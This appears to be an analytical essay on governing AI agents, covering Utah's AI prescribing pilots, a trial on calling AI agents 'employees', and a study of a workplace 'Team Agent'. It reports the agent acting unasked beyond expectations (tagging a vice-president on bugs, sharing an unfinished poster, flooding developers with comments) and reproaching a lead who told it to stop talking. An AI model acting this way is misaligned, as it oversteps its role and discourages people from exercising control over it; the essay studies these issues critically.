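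Britain's review of physician associates found that almost all the safety concerns arose at first diagnosis and treatment, so moving the app to acne treatment is a larger promotion than adding more renewals would have been. Utah has limited the danger by choosing a mild condition and drugs that rarely do serious harm, but the app still has to recognise when a rash isn't acne.

ASCO AI in Oncology describes three stages. A doctor approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the system prescribes by itself and a doctor reviews its decisions daily. After that, doctors review a sample every week. The state's own description of its model for such pilots instead requires two independent doctors to approve each prescription in the first stage, weekly reviews in the second, and monthly samples of at least 10% in the third. The second approval adds little if the second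 doctor simply trusts the first, as the Alabama lawyers trusted one another.

The state also requires at least 95% agreement and no missed "hard stops" (patients the system should have blocked or referred) before a pilot can advance. Nolla says that clinicians already agree with more than 96% of its recommendations. But even after 100 cases without a serious error, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 3%. That may be acceptable for acne cream, where a serious error is likely to be a bad rash or a missed referral, but it would not be for blood thinners.

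Two other pilots had not yet begun when ASCO AI in Oncology reported on them in October. August AI would renew prescriptions, and Expect Fitness would design pelvic floor exercises for women. By the time of the slides, the state had about 40 more proposals to assess.

The Utah Department of Commerce announced new pilots and partnerships with outside evaluators. The evaluators will vet new proposals, and the office says that auditing firms and academic health organisations will examine the systems' decision logs and test their safeguards. This should fix the most obvious weakness in Doctronic's early data if the evaluators see the original conversations and can follow up with patients. An evaluator who gets only the company's case summaries will miss the same things as the company's doctors.

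Utah can waive its own rules but not federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's system may be a medical device that needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Doctronic regards its system as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. Its executives would not tell ABC News whether they had sought the FDA's permission.

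### Rules borrowed from nurse practitioners

Morrell, Shachar and Weiss suggested in 2022 that medical AI could have three levels of autonomy, modelled on the full, reduced and restricted practice of nurse practitioners. One of their examples is a system for ear infections.

Under restricted practice, the system might examine an image of a child's eardrum and suggest an antibiotic, but a doctor would direct the treatment. Under reduced practice, it could prescribe within a written agreement, which might cover a simple infection in a ten-year-old but not a baby with a high fever. Under full practice, it could treat ear infections without a doctor's oversight, but it would not be allowed to treat sore throats.

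They would also have regulators review a system again after its software changes. Doctronic's plan to make its system less cautious is a good example of a change that should trigger a review, but reviewing every small update would discourage companies from fixing faults. A sensible rule would probably depend on whether the update could change which patients get a drug.

Utah's stages resemble this scheme, and the state's slides list "collaborative practice" as a possible long-term model for AI. But the doctors who supervise Doctronic's system are in a weaker position than a physician who can withdraw from a nurse practitioner's agreement, because Doctronic pays them and can presumably replace one who objects too often. The state could make these doctors more independent by choosing them itself, or by letting only the licensing division remove them.

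### A licence for software

Bressman and colleagues (2025) and Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel (2026) have instead proposed treating clinical AI systems more like doctors, by licensing them. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, told ABC News that Utah had in effect given a medical licence to something that is not human. He does not oppose AI prescribing but thinks a system should meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors, who first go through years of testing and training. Lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to license AI medical services.

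Utah's slides outline a possible licence, under which the FDA would evaluate the system's training, the state would monitor it through a "digital residency", and the licensing division would deal with misconduct afterwards. A licence is attractive because it can cover a broad and growing range of work, whereas agreements like Doctronic's have to be negotiated individually and each cover one company and one list of drugs.

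A doctor's licence, however, rests on assumptions that may fail for software. Someone who passes the exams and completes a residency has usually learned skills that nobody tested, such as noticing that a patient looks frightened or confused. An AI system might pass the same exams and still miss things that a first-year resident would catch. A residency for the AI would help expose such gaps, but only for the kinds of patient it included. The state would also have to decide who holds the licence, since several companies may build products on the same underlying model.

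Discipline is harder still to apply to software. At the meeting where the Utah board ratified its letter, it also interviewed clinicians on probation. Members asked one clinician's supervisor about his chart reviews and regular meetings, moved clinicians who were doing well to quarterly check-ins, and supported suspending the licence of a doctor who had failed to comply. Software has no livelihood to lose, so any deterrent has to act on the company that runs it or the doctors who lend their names to it.

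Discipline also serves to protect patients, and that function carries over better to AI. A regulator can take drugs off a system's list, as Utah did with flecainide, or put the system back under supervision. A company can also correct a fault in every copy of its software at once, whereas a board has to deal with careless doctors one by one. But a fault or a suspension also reaches every patient at once. A suspended doctor's patients can usually go to a colleague, but some of Doctronic's patients came to it because they had no doctor.

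Utah's rules for new pilots require a company to report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and the system then automatically goes back to having a doctor approve every prescription. This is practical while a pilot has a few hundred patients. Oskowitz hopes that AI will eventually let each doctor look after thousands more patients, and by then there may not be enough doctors to resume the checking.

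## What calling an AI an employee does to review and blame

Some companies present AI agents to managers as colleagues, with names, job titles and a place on the organisational chart. Utah's pilots don't do this with the system whose prescriptions doctors check. In January 2026 Wiles and colleagues tested whether presenting an agent as a colleague changes how carefully managers review its work and whom they hold responsible for mistakes.

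Calling the AI an employee had no significant effect across all the managers. Those who believed that an "AI employee" had drafted their documents reviewed them about as accurately as those who believed the same documents came from an AI tool. A difference appeared only among managers whose organisations already list AI agents on their org charts. Those managers reviewed the AI employee's work less accurately, asked more often for someone else to check it, and took less responsibility for it. This second result has received most of the publicity, although it comes from far fewer people.

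### Who calls AI an employee

The managers in the trial came from the survey of 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources (HR) or finance at private companies. Of those surveyed, 23% reported AI agents on an organisational or workflow chart, and 31% said their leaders present AI as an employee or teammate. The researchers found respondents through a firm that supplies experts for business research, so the percentages may not hold for companies in general.

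Managers whose organisations put AI on the organisation chart were more likely to work for large companies. Of these managers, 31% worked for companies with more than 10,000 employees, compared with 17% of the other managers. In the same group, 51% said their organisation described AI as a teammate and 76% said it described AI as a tool, so at least a quarter must have heard both.

*Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026) reports that some leaders call AI agents employees because they assume a humanlike description will make the technology feel less foreign to workers, while others want to signal ambition to investors or customers. One logistics executive told Wiles and colleagues that the company's agent was "technically an equivalent peer on your team", with a job description and performance targets.

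Staff do not always welcome AI tools being treated as employees. In 2024, the software company Lattice announced that it would onboard, train and manage AI "employees" much like people, then withdrew some of the plan after criticism (Rogelberg, 2026, *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*). Lattice had laid off 15% of its staff before the announcement.

### Three descriptions of the same documents

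About a week after the survey, 857 of the managers returned for the experiment. The researchers excluded 44 who failed a simple attention check, which left 813. The trial's public registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), gives the dates as 9 to 16 January 2026 and the expected final sample as about 790.

Each manager had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with errors planted in them. HR managers received job descriptions and finance managers received budgets. The researchers randomly divided the managers into three groups and told each group something different about where the documents came from.

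The first group read that they had drafted the documents with an AI tool they had recently started using. The second read that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an AI employee that had joined their team six months earlier as a direct report and appeared on the department's org chart. The third read that the drafts came from Alex, a human employee with the same tenure and the same place on the chart.

The researchers scored the reviews with a measure called F1, which combines two others. *Recall* is the share of the planted errors that a manager found, and *precision* is the share of the manager's flags that marked real errors. A manager who flagged every line would have perfect recall but terrible precision, and F1 penalises both kinds of failure:

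F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose the documents contain 50 errors. A manager flags 23 passages, and 16 of them are errors. Her precision is 70%, her recall is 32% and her F1 is 0.44. If she had flagged 20 passages and been right about 13, her F1 would have been 0.37.

After the review, managers could ask for another person to check the documents. They also divided 100 points of responsibility for the documents among themselves, their team, the AI system, the organisation's leaders and anyone else.

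### What changed and for whom

The first figure in each table cell is the average for managers who thought they were reviewing an AI tool's work. The second is that average plus the estimated effect of describing the tool as an AI employee.

| Outcome | All managers | No AI agents on chart | AI agents on chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review accuracy (F1) | 0.48 → 0.48 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.44 → 0.37 |
| Asked for further review at a possible cost | 46% → 48% | 45% → 42% | 50% → 72% |
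| Responsibility assigned to self | 59% → 58% | 62% → 62% | 51% → 42% |
| Responsibility assigned to the AI system | 14% → 17% | 12% → 14% | 19% → 27% |

In the last column, accuracy fell by about 7 points, or 16%, and requests for further review rose by 22 points. Managers assigned about 9 points less responsibility to themselves and about 8 points more to the AI system. HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, a trade press account of the July 2026 version of the study, also reports the 16% drop. A later account reports a 17% fall in errors detected but otherwise gives the same main figures.

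Managers treated ALEX-3 differently from a human subordinate. In organisations with AI on the chart, they reviewed the human Alex's documents about 5 points more accurately than ALEX-3's, and asked for fewer further reviews. So the word "employee" alone does not seem to make people careless. In the later version, Wiles and colleagues compare the managers' behaviour to hot potato, a game in which each player tries to pass the potato on before being caught with it.

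Wiles explained the difference to HCAMag using the example of a spreadsheet. Someone who finds a mistake in a spreadsheet thinks, "I made a mistake", but if everyone at the office calls the spreadsheet Steve, that person may believe Steve made it. Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* reports another interview, in which a manager said that colleagues ask why "Kevin", their agent, made a mistake.

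This happens only where AI is on the org chart, and Wiles and colleagues suggest that this is because the description has to be believable. A manager whose company has no AI employees may treat ALEX-3 as an odd detail in an exercise and review the budget as usual. For someone who already works with an AI employee, the scenario is familiar. Similarly, British patients had reason to trust the title "physician associate" because the health service had chosen it.

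Another possible explanation is that organisations that put AI on the organisation chart may also have routines for checking its work, such as a second reviewer. A manager used to those routines might reasonably do a lighter first check and pass the document on. The trial cannot distinguish this from a loss of personal responsibility, and both could be true.

Calling the AI an employee did not clearly make managers more willing to give it authority. Among managers outside the organisations with AI charts, about 41% of those who reviewed the tool's work recommended giving such an assistant at least partial authority to decide without human intervention. The share was about 6 points higher when the AI was called an employee, which could be chance, and 25 points higher when the assistant was described as human. Managers could therefore feel less responsible for the AI's work without wanting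 to give it more authority.

### Was asking for help a mistake?

The details of the trial support a kinder interpretation of the rise in requests for further review than the one in press accounts, which have treated it as buck-passing. Matthew Kropp, a BCG partner and one of the researchers, told Rogelberg that it creates "churn and excess overhead", and Wiles described managers as "kicking it down the road".

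Almost all managers (98% in the comparison group) wanted another reviewer when they risked nothing by asking. The researchers therefore asked again with reward tickets at stake. Managers who asked for help gained three tickets if they had caught fewer than half the errors and lost three if they had caught more than half. Those who did not ask kept the tickets they had.

The average manager caught about 41% of the errors. Asking for help was the right decision for many of them and a mistake only for those who had done well. Among managers with AI on the chart, those reviewing ALEX-3's work made the right decision about asking for help, given their performance, about 17 percentage points more often than those reviewing the tool's work. The ALEX-3 reviewers had done a worse job of reviewing the documents, and more of them asked for the help they needed.

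The managers may not have known how badly they had done. When the researchers compared managers' requests for help with their assessments of their own work, describing the AI as an employee made no clear difference. If most people in a group have missed most of the errors, the group's decisions will improve whenever more members ask for help, whatever their reasons.

Managers with AI on the chart found about 37% of the errors in the tool's documents, and half asked for another review. In ALEX-3's documents, they found about 30% of the errors, and 72% asked for another review. Suppose the second reviewer always finds 37% of the remaining errors, and a manager's decision to ask for a review doesn't depend on how many errors the manager found. By this rough calculation, the company would catch about 49% of the errors in both cases, but it would need 72 extra reviews per hundred managers for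 ALEX-3's documents instead of 50. Calling the AI an employee would therefore take up more of the company's time without lowering quality.

This depends on the second reviewer starting from scratch. One who assumes that the first reviewer checked ALEX-3's budgets, as the second law firm did with the State Farm brief, will catch much less than 37%. Wiles and colleagues did not observe any later review or the final quality of the documents, so nobody knows which outcome is closer to the truth. They also point out that asking for a second review "creates a record that the manager did not sign off alone", which is a less admirable reason to ask.

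### How much weight the subgroup can bear

The researchers do not say in their March draft how many of the 813 managers had AI on the chart. If the share was still 23%, about 187 did, or roughly 62 for each of the three descriptions. The 22-point rise in requests for review would then equal about 14 people. Even fewer of the managers with AI on the chart contributed to the accuracy result, because only 713 managers in the whole trial submitted documents the researchers could score.

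The groups are small, so the estimates are imprecise. The description's effect on accuracy differed by about 8 points between managers with and without AI on the chart, but the range implied by the standard errors is about 1 to 16 points. The evidence on requests for review is stronger, with a difference of 25 points and a range of about 8 to 42. The evidence on blame, the finding in most of the headlines, is the weakest, because the changes in responsibility assigned to oneself and to the AI are both not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

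It also matters whether the researchers planned to look at this subgroup before they saw the data, because anyone who splits a sample by industry, size, age and job title will probably find an effect somewhere. Bedard's public registration lists the three descriptions and the main outcomes but does not mention AI on charts, and the full analysis plan is not public. Ragnar Heil, who builds AI systems for companies and wrote about the later version in November 2026, says the split was not the primary one the researchers had registered.

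Wiles and colleagues checked whether other differences could explain the result. They split the managers by daily AI use, by whether they worked in technology and by company size, but none of the splits reproduced the whole pattern. Blame also shifted in companies with fewer than 1,000 employees, where managers assigned about 5.5 points more responsibility to the AI employee than to the tool, with no change in accuracy or requests for review. This fits poorly with the idea that managers blame the AI only where the organization chart lists it, since listing AI on the chart was more common in large companies.

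The researchers randomised the descriptions but could not randomise which companies had AI on their charts. Managers at those companies held less senior posts on average and used AI more. Even if the effect is real, the trial cannot show that adding an AI agent to a chart causes it, and removing one might not change how managers behave.

The descriptions also differed in more than the word "employee". Managers had only recently started using the tool, while ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months, and people tend to be more careful with something new. The human Alex had been there just as long, and managers did not review his work as lightly, which suggests that time on the team alone doesn't explain the difference. But a cleaner test would have described the tool as in use for six months too.

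The exercise was also very different from office work. The colleagues were invented, nobody would lose a job over a missed error in ALEX-3's budget, and the managers had no history with ALEX-3. The 20-minute limit may be the most realistic part. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) describes workers who can do a task themselves, delegate it to AI, or delegate it and check the result. It notes that checking often weakens under time pressure and complexity, which is when failures are most likely.

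Three of the four researchers work for BCG's research institute, and BCG advises companies on adopting AI. They recommend that firms redesign their work around AI, which a consultancy could help with. But they published and plainly described the null average result, which a firm looking only for a marketable finding might not have done.

The trial is good evidence that calling an AI an employee makes little difference to most managers. The evidence that it matters at companies that have taken the idea seriously is only suggestive, and someone should repeat the trial with several hundred managers from such companies before anyone relies on the 16% figure.

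### How the result spread

Many readers will have seen this finding reported more broadly. In *AI agents are not your “coworkers”*, published in *MIT Technology Review*, O’Donnell (2026) wrote that people caught 18% fewer errors when the work came from an "AI employee" instead of a chatbot. Rogelberg, writing in *Fortune*, likewise presents the lower accuracy and the shift in blame as applying to everyone who reviewed the AI employee's work. Neither writer mentions that the effect occurred only among managers with AI on the org chart.

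The general claim also appears in BCG's summary of the *Harvard Business Review* article by Kropp and colleagues, so journalists did not invent it. The summary describes a study of more than 1,200 managers, then gives the same 18%, 9-point and 8-point figures without mentioning a subgroup. More than 1,200 managers answered the survey, but only 813 were in the trial's final sample, and the figures describe perhaps a quarter of those 813. HCAMag and Krass also open with the general claim, but go on to explain that most managers barely changed.

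The 18% and the 16% probably measure different things. In the March draft, the share of errors found by managers with AI on the chart fell about 7 points from 37%, a relative drop of about 19%. The 16% refers to F1, which also accounts for false alarms.

In the March draft, the trial found that calling AI an employee had no effect on managers' worries about job security. In the survey, managers whose leaders called AI a teammate were more worried about losing their jobs and less trusting of how their company would use AI. Rogelberg instead reports this pattern among managers who reviewed the AI employee's work. The survey result is a correlation, and it might arise because companies that call AI a teammate are also the ones planning to replace people. Describing AI as an employee also did not make managers in the trial more eager to adopt it, as leaders hope it will.

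### Doctors who know it is a tool

Reviewers can miss errors even when they know who the author is. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors six written cases and let them consult diagnostic advice from ChatGPT. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases.

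Doctors given the flawed advice averaged 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others. They were free to ignore the advice, and nobody had told them that ChatGPT was a colleague. The trial was small and involved no real patients. It also had no group that worked without AI, so it cannot show whether the flawed advice left doctors worse off than no advice at all. But it suggests that training people to be sceptical is not enough to prevent automation bias.

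Relying on AI may also make people worse at the work they are supposed to check. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. The doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. Before the centres introduced AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. Afterwards, the rate in colonoscopies done without AI was 22.4%.

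This was not a randomised trial, and the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed over the same months. A six-point drop within about three months also seems fast for the loss of a skill that takes years to acquire. Doctors may instead have become less attentive when the highlights were missing. Whether they had lost skill or attention, the doctors responsible for catching the machine's mistakes had become less likely to do so.

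Losing practice at checking invoices could matter more for a finance manager than what the org chart calls the AI agent. If she stops reading invoices because the agent, Heath Ledger, reads them, she may be poor at spotting a false one after a year, even if she feels fully responsible for the payment.

### Feeling responsible and being liable

Managers in the trial could assign 27% of the responsibility to an AI system, but a court cannot collect damages from software. The law leaves much unclear about how people and companies should divide those damages. Bramwell (2026), in *Who's to Blame if AI Fails at Work?*, reports on a Wharton study in which managers said it was unclear who should be held responsible when AI goes wrong.

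In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduction after travelling. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused to refund the difference.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in February 2024, the airline argued that its chatbot was in effect a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The tribunal found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. Air Canada also said that Moffatt could have found the correct policy on another page, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part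 of the website against another.

The decision does not bind other courts, and the sum was small. It matters because a company lost after publicly making the argument that some managers seem to make privately about ALEX-3.

California has since ruled out a similar defence. AB 316, a law in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from avoiding liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If Heath Ledger wrongly cancels a supplier's payment, the firm cannot answer the supplier's claim by saying that the agent acted alone.

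AB 316 stops the firm from using the excuse that the AI acted on its own, which would become more tempting as agents do more without being asked. The law does not make the firm liable automatically. The supplier still has to show a breach of contract, carelessness or some other ground for the claim, and the firm can still argue that it did not cause the loss or that someone else shares the fault.

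The European Union's new Product Liability Directive approaches the problem from the manufacturer's side by treating software, including AI, as a product. Member states must apply it to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. As in other product liability cases, an injured person does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can also presume a defect, or its link to the damage, if the technology makes these too hard to prove. Only individuals can claim, and they can do so for injury, damaged property or the loss of private data, but not for purely financial loss.

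A separate EU law, the AI Act, sets rules for human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants. Makers must design these systems so that a person can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. The Act names automation bias as something overseers should remain aware of. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment in July postponed them to December 2027 for most high-risk systems and to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

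An ordinary invoice agent would probably not count as high-risk, so Heath Ledger's manager may get none of this protection. For the systems it covers, the Act can require a company to make its overseers aware of automation bias, but the doctors in Pakistan had been through training too. In the survey, 66% of managers with AI on the chart said they review AI content more thoroughly, compared with 59% of other managers, but this did not prevent the drop in accuracy.

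### The person who gets the blame

If the AI cannot answer for a mistake, someone else has to, and that person may be blamed unfairly. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) used the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The person protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the passengers by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish's examples include the crew of Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the crew were left in a confusing situation.

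This is the opposite of what happened in the trial, where managers shifted some responsibility away from themselves for errors they could realistically have caught. But both can happen in the same office. A manager may feel that Kevin made the mistake, then find during an audit that her signature is on all 200 approvals.

Wiles and colleagues recommend giving each agent a human owner who answers for its work, and setting minimum standards of review for important decisions. As Wiles told HCAMag, "Every agent is owned by a person". This is sensible, but lawyers already work under a similar rule, and some still file unchecked citations despite the sanctions. An owner who lacks the time to read the agent's work or the authority to switch it off would take the blame for errors they had little chance to prevent.

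Nobody has tested whether naming an owner would reverse the effect in the trial, though it would not be hard to do. Researchers could take a new group of managers with AI on their charts and, before the reading starts, tell half of them that they alone will have to explain any error left in ALEX-3's documents. They could also give some managers 40 minutes instead of 20, to find out whether those who miss errors need a stronger sense of responsibility or just more time.

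## An AI teammate in working teams

ALEX-3 was fictional, but in September 2026 Qadri and colleagues published a study of a real agent, which they call Team Agent. It had joined more than 20 teams at a large technology company and given over 11,000 responses in five months. The researchers do not name the company, but they and the agent's developers all work at Google.

The researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 of the teams. Eleven were software engineers, and the others were programme managers, research scientists and a product manager. Four had used the agent for about a week and four for five months. The researchers chose both people who liked the agent and people who did not, so the interviews show the range of reactions but not how common each one was.

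The study has other limits. All the participants worked at one company, where people are unusually keen to try AI, and the agent was partly an experiment that its developers were still changing. The researchers relied on what people told them and did not measure changes in how the teams worked. Some of the authors had built the agent, but the interviewers had not, and they did not share the raw interviews with the developers. The developers commented on the technical description after the paper was written up. They do not seem to have softened the paper, since much of it is unflattering to the agent.

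### Access and controls

Each team had its own copy of the agent, with a separate account and a memory specific to that team. The team could give it the same access to chats, documents, code and bug reports as a human colleague. Anyone could tag it with a request. It could also act without being asked, such as by filing a bug report when people discussed a fault in the chat, or writing up an idea as a document when they were brainstorming. The developers had told it to be friendly and sociable, and it also coached people on how they spoke to one another.

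Every team member signed a consent form before the agent joined. An administrator chose which folders, documents and bug lists the agent could open by default, and members could adjust its access to individual files. Teams could restrict its private messages to people on an allow list. Anyone could add the tag #NoAgent to a message, document or bug to stop the agent from reading it. A team could also remove the agent from its chat.

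These controls mostly governed what Team Agent could read and whom it could contact. Unlike a nurse practitioner's collaborative agreement, which lists what she may do, they largely left when to act up to the model and any instructions the team had written. The controls also depended on people using them properly. One participant could not remember anyone on the team agreeing to receive private messages from the agent, although the allow list was meant to ensure that they had.

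### Acting unasked

Some of the agent's best work came from its freedom to act. It found a bug in a way that one participant thought no human would have tried. In a channel with 1,500 members, it persuaded two people who were dominating the conversation to move to a side thread. Stopping it from acting on its own initiative would have prevented these successes as well as the mistakes.

One of the agent's mistakes was to tag a vice-president in 16 engineering bugs, treating an executive as someone who fixes bugs. A new employee with the same access would probably have hesitated to tag a vice-president even once.

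In another team, someone had left an unfinished poster in a shared folder. When a colleague asked how it was going, the poster's author said it was looking good and that they couldn't wait to show everyone. The agent then posted the link. The agent and the rest of the team had permission to open the folder, but the author had not meant anyone to look yet. The #NoAgent tag would have prevented this only if the author had foreseen the problem.

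Stricter rules about sharing have a drawback too. The developers kept people's private conversations with the agent out of its work in group chats. One participant pointed out that a good programme manager uses what people say in private to handle the group better, without repeating it. Team Agent could not do this. Another participant said that even engineers sometimes misjudged what to share.

The agent also compared versions of shared documents and treated the differences as errors. It left so many comments that developers arrived the next morning to a stream of notifications and stopped work to read them. One participant said it "stole time away from a lot of developers that morning". Producing the comments took no effort from the agent's users, but a person had to decide whether each one mattered. Qadri and colleagues add that people have no easy way to isolate and reverse an agent's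 changes in office software.

### The request that nobody answered

In the most worrying episode, which involved no obvious error, a participant described asking for help in the team chat and getting a response from the agent that did not help at all. Colleagues saw the response, assumed that someone was dealing with the problem and said nothing.

The participant called this a "bystander effect", the psychological term for people being less likely to help when others who could help are present. A wrong comment on a document at least annoys someone enough to correct it. Here the colleagues had no reason to look again, and only the person still waiting for help knew anything was wrong.

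This is one person's account, but an experiment with students suggests something similar. SmarterArticles' *The Loudest Voice in the Room* (2026) describes how Nia Nixon and colleagues gave 33 small groups about eighteen minutes to decide whether to rescue a stranded climber. In 16 groups, one of the three members was an AI system with the persona of a peer. It talked more than anyone else and contributed the least new information. The two humans in these groups became less responsive to each other and reported a weaker sense of belonging. The experiment supports the participant's account only indirectly, because nobody in it was ignoring a colleague's request for help and the groups lasted only minutes.

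A team could partly fix this by making the agent's reactions look different from a person's, as Qadri and colleagues recommend for the agent's actions in chat. It could also keep a request marked as open until a named person takes it.

### Criticism from an agent

Several participants wanted the agent to challenge them. One said that a good technical programme manager "will call you on your BS" and wanted the same from the agent. Another was glad when the agent told them their work had drifted from the team's plan. A manager thought it would be good for the agent to speak up if the manager behaved badly in the team chat and no colleague was willing to say so. This hope is reasonable because an agent, unlike a first officer who has to correct a captain, has no career to protect.

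Others rejected criticism from an agent altogether. One called feedback "a manager thing", and another welcomed career advice from senior colleagues but would have strongly disliked it from software. The agent's coaching gave them some grounds for this, since it took a sarcastic joke literally and sent a private message objecting to the joke's language and mood. One participant felt they had to be "super positive all the time" in case the agent complained.

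People seem to have accepted challenges about the work more readily than challenges about their manners or careers, though the manager's wish is an exception. This makes sense, because people can check a claim about the project plan against the plan. Judging tone requires knowing the people involved, which was one of the agent's weaknesses. As a side effect, some people moved to private chats without the agent, where they could talk freely about hiring or just be on their own. If candid discussion moves there, colleagues who remain in the shared chat may hear less disagreement than before the agent arrived.

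The agent also objected to public criticism. When an engineering lead told it in a team-wide channel to "stop talking", it replied privately that it appreciated direct feedback but, as a team member, would prefer not to receive it in public. The lead was impressed and shared the message with the group, and a colleague concluded, "It has a feeling."

The message is weak evidence of a feeling, because the developers had instructed the agent to behave like a friendly teammate, who might write the same thing. It matters more for oversight, because telling an agent to stop is the simplest control people have over it, and they may do so less often if they expect it to reproach them. An agent can usefully question a plan, but people should be able to silence it without having to consider its dignity.

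People can feel this reluctance even without being reproached. *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (2026) reports that when an AI agent was more prominent in a group discussion, people were more willing to challenge it together, and one sceptic could get the others to examine its suggestions. But they also hesitated to interrupt it and invited it to speak when the conversation slowed, which gave it more chances to influence them.

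### One agent with many people instructing it

One participant compared Team Agent to an intern with nine people telling it what to do. A human intern can ask the manager whose work comes first and soon learns whose requests can wait, but the teams had not settled where the agent ranked or who could correct it.

Part of the difficulty comes from how developers train language models. As Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, the training data usually contain a single "user" whose requests the model should satisfy. When several people share an agent, the software typically puts all their messages into that one role and labels each with the sender's name. The model can read the names, but it has no built-in way to represent who outranks whom or who is allowed to know what.

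Researchers tested 26 models on simulated office conflicts. In one, a chief executive orders a halt to a project while an engineer asks to continue it and blog about progress. Nearly all the models carried out instructions less accurately when people disagreed. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell from 94% to 87%, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5's from 86% to 62%. Many models also became worse at keeping secrets as a conversation went on. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth, so a short trial would have made it look safer than it was.

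These tests had correct answers because Yang and colleagues told the models how much authority each person had. Nine colleagues of equal rank may never have decided whose instructions take priority. The order of the text might then decide it, which is a poor way to settle the question. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, found that agents given two conflicting instructions in a single message followed the first between 72% and 95% of the time. They varied where instructions came from and how they reached the model, but did not test a real team.

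Shared memory makes conflicts harder to notice. One participant could tell the agent to respond less, and it would reply "Sure", but the participant had no idea where it had recorded the change. A colleague who later wondered why the agent was responding less would have had no obvious place to look.

A sensible rule might let anyone on the team stop the agent but allow only one named person to expand what it does. An unnecessary stop usually does little harm, and the team can discuss it afterwards.

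### Why autonomy should come in steps

Team Agent had nearly all its powers from the start. One participant said, "It hasn't earned its space, it has asserted its space." Another said a team would give a junior employee easy tasks first, and more freedom only after they had done those well.

Participants had practical reasons for wanting the agent to start with small tasks. One learned early "not to trust it" and began to ignore it, so they missed its good suggestions too. Another felt obliged to watch everything it did. Starting small limits the harm from early mistakes and gives people time to learn when the agent needs checking.

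Some teams set up their own probation periods for AI agents. One treated the agent as a new hire and gave it low-stakes jobs in the team's chat, where members could correct it. Another kept it in what a participant called a "walled garden". A third participant suggested letting an agent act unasked only after it handles direct requests well. These teams relied on their impressions rather than numerical thresholds like those in Utah's prescribing pilots.

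Trust also depended on how the agent was introduced. People who felt they had chosen to experiment with it forgave its early failures, while one person who felt it had been "thrust upon us" disliked its initiative from the start. People who never agreed to work with the agent may still distrust it after it has performed well, and an enthusiastic team may give it more authority too soon.

### Uneven ability

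Even a careful probation period can mislead. One participant noticed that the agent did some things very well and others very badly, which is rare in a person. It could be excellent at debugging and still get "all the social norms wrong".

A human engineer who can trace an obscure fault usually also knows not to send the report to a vice-president. People also notice their own weaknesses and work around them. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that AI systems lack some of these abilities, and that intuitions about how their performance will carry over from one task to another are therefore badly wrong.

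Newer models remain uneven as teammates. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) put 19 models in small simulated teams, each with a scripted colleague who caused a particular problem. They scored a model only on tasks it could solve alone when given all the facts, so a low score reflects trouble with teamwork more than lack of technical skill.

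| What the model had to do | Tests passed by leading models |
|---|---|
| Refuse an unsafe shortcut or report misconduct | At least 93% |
| Bring an upset colleague back into the work | 45% |
| Resolve a conflict over how to divide something | 14% |

The last figure looks worse than it is, because a full pass required the best possible agreement and most deals still preserved much of the joint benefit. But the gap between the first two rows is large, so a team that tested only whether an agent refuses dangerous requests would learn little about how it treats a worried colleague. The high safety scores came from tests with one difficult teammate. In larger teams, group pressure led models to approve more unsafe actions.

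The economist Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, uses a bridge to explain why average scores can mislead. Suppose the pylons are tasks an AI system has mastered, and the spans between them are tasks where it has to guess. Longer spans are more dangerous. If half the spans are 2 metres long and half are 8, the average span is 5 metres. But someone crossing the bridge spends only a fifth of the distance on short spans and four-fifths on long ones, so the average span under their feet is

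0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres.

A user can therefore meet more of a system's weaknesses than its average suggests. If its makers double the number of pylons, the spans shrink to 1 and 4 metres, so the system is better, but it is just as uneven and the user still covers four-fifths of the distance on the longer spans. A user who could see the pylons would cross only the short spans, but Gans shows that learning from experience where they are can be slow when tasks differ in many ways.

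This simplified theory assumes that tasks fall evenly along the bridge. A team that starts an agent on easy work violates that assumption, because it tests mostly short spans. The agent's early record will then look better than its later one, even if the agent does not change.

A team that grants an AI agent autonomy one task at a time, as medical educators do with trainees, should treat acting without being asked as a separate task. If the agent correctly files 50 bug reports on request, the team learns that the agent can write them, but not whether it can tell when a conversation calls for one.

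### What other workers want

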